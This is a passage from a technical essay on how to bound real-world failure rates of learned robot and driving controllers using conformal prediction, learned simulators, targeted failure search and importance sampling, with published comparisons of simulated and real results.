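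After training the model and a control policy, they compared predicted and actual paths in 1,000 runs. They used the errors to draw a band around each predicted path, wide enough to contain the actual path with a probability of at least 90 per cent. They then took 2,000 new starting states and checked whether the whole band stayed inside the safe region. If it did so for a share $v$ of $N$ starting states, their theorem gives the probability of a safe run as at least

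$$\left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance that the actual path leaves the band, and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the guaranteed probability of safety cannot exceed $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83 per cent. Even if every band is safe, the theorem does not rule out failure in about 17 per cent of runs.

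The theorem also assumes 90 per cent coverage from every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal calibration guarantees it only on average over starting states. A run can fail only if its band touches the unsafe region or its path leaves the band, so adding the probabilities of these two events, instead of multiplying, seems to fix the problem.

Direct counting would support a stronger claim about the overall failure rate. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs had entered an unsafe state, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on that rate. The bands, however, give a separate prediction for each new starting state before the system acts, and they can guide training. In the cart-and-pole task, the policy trained with the bands had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five comparison methods had one beyond 20 steps. In some quadcopter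 tasks, two other methods had guarantees just as long, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

Ma and colleagues tested their method in seven simulated settings. They assume that the system can observe its complete state, so the guarantee would not apply to a robot whose camera cannot detect how hot the wax is.

### Clean runs in a learned simulator

A learned dynamics model can generate thousands of runs overnight, and the rule of three applies to them as well. It limits the failure rate inside the model, however, and engineers need the failure rate in reality. Let $r$ be the share of real failures that also occur in the simulator when engineers repeat the run there. The simulated failure rate is then at least $r$ times the real one, so

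$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{r}$$

Three hundred simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the simulated failure rate, $p_{\text{sim}}$. If the simulator reproduces 95 per cent of real failures, the limit on the real failure rate is barely higher. If it reproduces only 13 per cent, as DreamDojo-GR1 14B did with the altered actions in MiraBench, the limit rises to 7.7 per cent. If it reproduces none, simulated runs without a failure provide no evidence of safety, however many there are.

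Engineers can estimate $r$ only from real failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $r$ is at least 95 per cent, they need 59 real failures, and the simulator must reproduce all of them. Engineers still need these failures even if the simulator replaces a very large number of ordinary test runs. The failures must also resemble those the new policy would have, or the exchangeability assumption is violated again.

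Wang and colleagues add that testing a system inside a model is evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that system. If a robot's planner and simulator learned from the same recordings, they may share an error, and the simulator would then show the planner's mistake as a success.

Simulators can also produce failures that do not occur in reality. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving system on a real course, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with realistic images reconstructed from camera recordings. The system could drive the real course, but it failed all three runs in the ordinary simulator. It completed all three in the reconstructed one, where its path was also closer to the path it took on the real course.

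A learned simulator's false failures are easier to deal with than the real failures it misses, because engineers can check each failure it predicts but don't know to look for the others. The simulator is therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none.

Checking a safety claim can itself be dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of a controller that spins a reversing car to face the other way, and a mistake can roll the car over. Simulation identified conditions in which the manoeuvre should succeed, and the real car attempted it under those conditions, reversing at about 6 metres per second. Comparing the simulated and real results revealed a defect that neither showed alone. But close agreement under such mild conditions would be weak evidence about the speeds at which the car might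 roll over, because the real tests were designed to avoid failures.

### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, choosing test cases carefully can save far more time than running them faster. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even after 300,000 random tests, as many episodes as the agent was trained on, there would have been about a 6.5 per cent chance of seeing no fall.

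The researchers trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a racetrack. The final agent failed too rarely to provide training examples, so they used episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often, and also gave the network information about how far training had progressed. To search for a failure, they sampled many starting situations, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

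| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random tests | Episodes to find a failure, targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Across five agents for each task, the search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Finding a fall took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Repeating the starting situations that had caused failures during training was less reliable. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell from others.

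A targeted search exaggerates the failure rate because it concentrates on difficult cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how common its starting situation is in normal use, and $q(x_i)$ is how common it is in the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are difficult, the agent fails in a tenth of those, and it never fails elsewhere. If engineers draw half of 1,000 tests from the difficult situations, they will see about 50 failures. Difficult situations are 50 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is therefore about one failure in 1,000, which matches the true rate. With 1,000 random tests, they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

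For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The method works if the situations that were hardest for the weaker agents are also the hardest for the final one. The predicted failure rates for the final agent don't have to be accurate, because dividing every predicted risk by 1,000 leaves the ranking of situations unchanged. It doesn't work when the final agent fails in a new way. The Road Runner agent that waited for the coyote in the corner is a likely example, because a predictor trained on its earlier deaths might have ranked that corner as safe.

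In such a case, the weighted estimate will usually be too low, because the tests seldom include the dangerous situation. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests. The random tests also protect against a predictor that is worse than chance, but they cannot find a failure too rare to appear in them.

A more recent form of targeted search uses general AI models to propose dangerous situations, so it does not depend on failures of earlier agents. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. A language model helps select scenes with a hazard that the robot can avoid only by combining the instruction with what the camera shows. An image editor adds the hazard to a picture of a real table, and a video world model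 predicts what the robot's policy would do there.

In one example, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. They do not report how many simulated hazards they tried to reproduce, how many attempts succeeded, or how many real hazards the simulator missed. The examples show that the search can find real faults, but they do not give an estimate of $r$.

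In the laptop example, the dynamics model had to predict only that the robot would close the lid, because a person could recognise the danger to the screen. As with the penalised strip at the platform's edge, human judgement made it unnecessary to simulate the damage.

### Published comparisons with reality

Choromanski and colleagues also ran one of the larger comparisons between a learned simulator and reality, with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. They adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to predict what four cameras would see given the robot's planned movements. They then ran eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on the robot, and people judged whether each eight-second attempt succeeded.

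The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were lower, perhaps because it simulated contact and small objects poorly. MiraBench found the opposite bias, optimism. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

For the best policy, the researchers also changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or replaced the object to be moved. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt the policy's performance most and toys least. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The simulator's ranking error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure compares each condition with those the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success rate, and averages these differences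 across conditions.

These results are good evidence that the simulator can help engineers choose between policies, but they do not show that it can certify a policy as safe. A simulator could match a policy's real success rate of 80 per cent while predicting failures in entirely different scenes. The published figures compare only overall rates, not how often the simulated and real outcomes agreed in the same scene. In addition, most of the failures were unsuccessful attempts at a task, which are far more common than accidents.

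The real success rates are uncertain too, because each policy was tested on only 80 combinations. In a similar example, NVIDIA calculates that a policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 runs could have a true success rate between 80.5 and 95.9 per cent.

Waymo has built a world model for driving on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light. Engineers can use it to simulate a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant or a vehicle driving the wrong way, and to replay a recorded drive with different actions. Waymo argues that the model can represent events Waymo's cars have never recorded because Genie 3 was trained on a vast range of videos.

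The announcement reports no comparison of simulated and real outcomes, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The simulations may still reveal faults, such as a car that fails to slow down for an elephant. But an absence of failures in simulation would support a safety claim about real roads only to the extent that the model reproduces real failures. For an event that no car has recorded, there is no real outcome to compare with the simulated one.

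Waymo could test the model on hazards that its cars have met by withholding recordings of near-collisions from training, starting the simulator a few seconds before each one, and applying the actions that the car took. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check, which compares how a system behaves in simulated and real conditions, from checks on how closely the conditions themselves match. Both matter, but realistic simulated rain does little to support a safety claim if the simulated car stops sooner on the wet road than the real one would.
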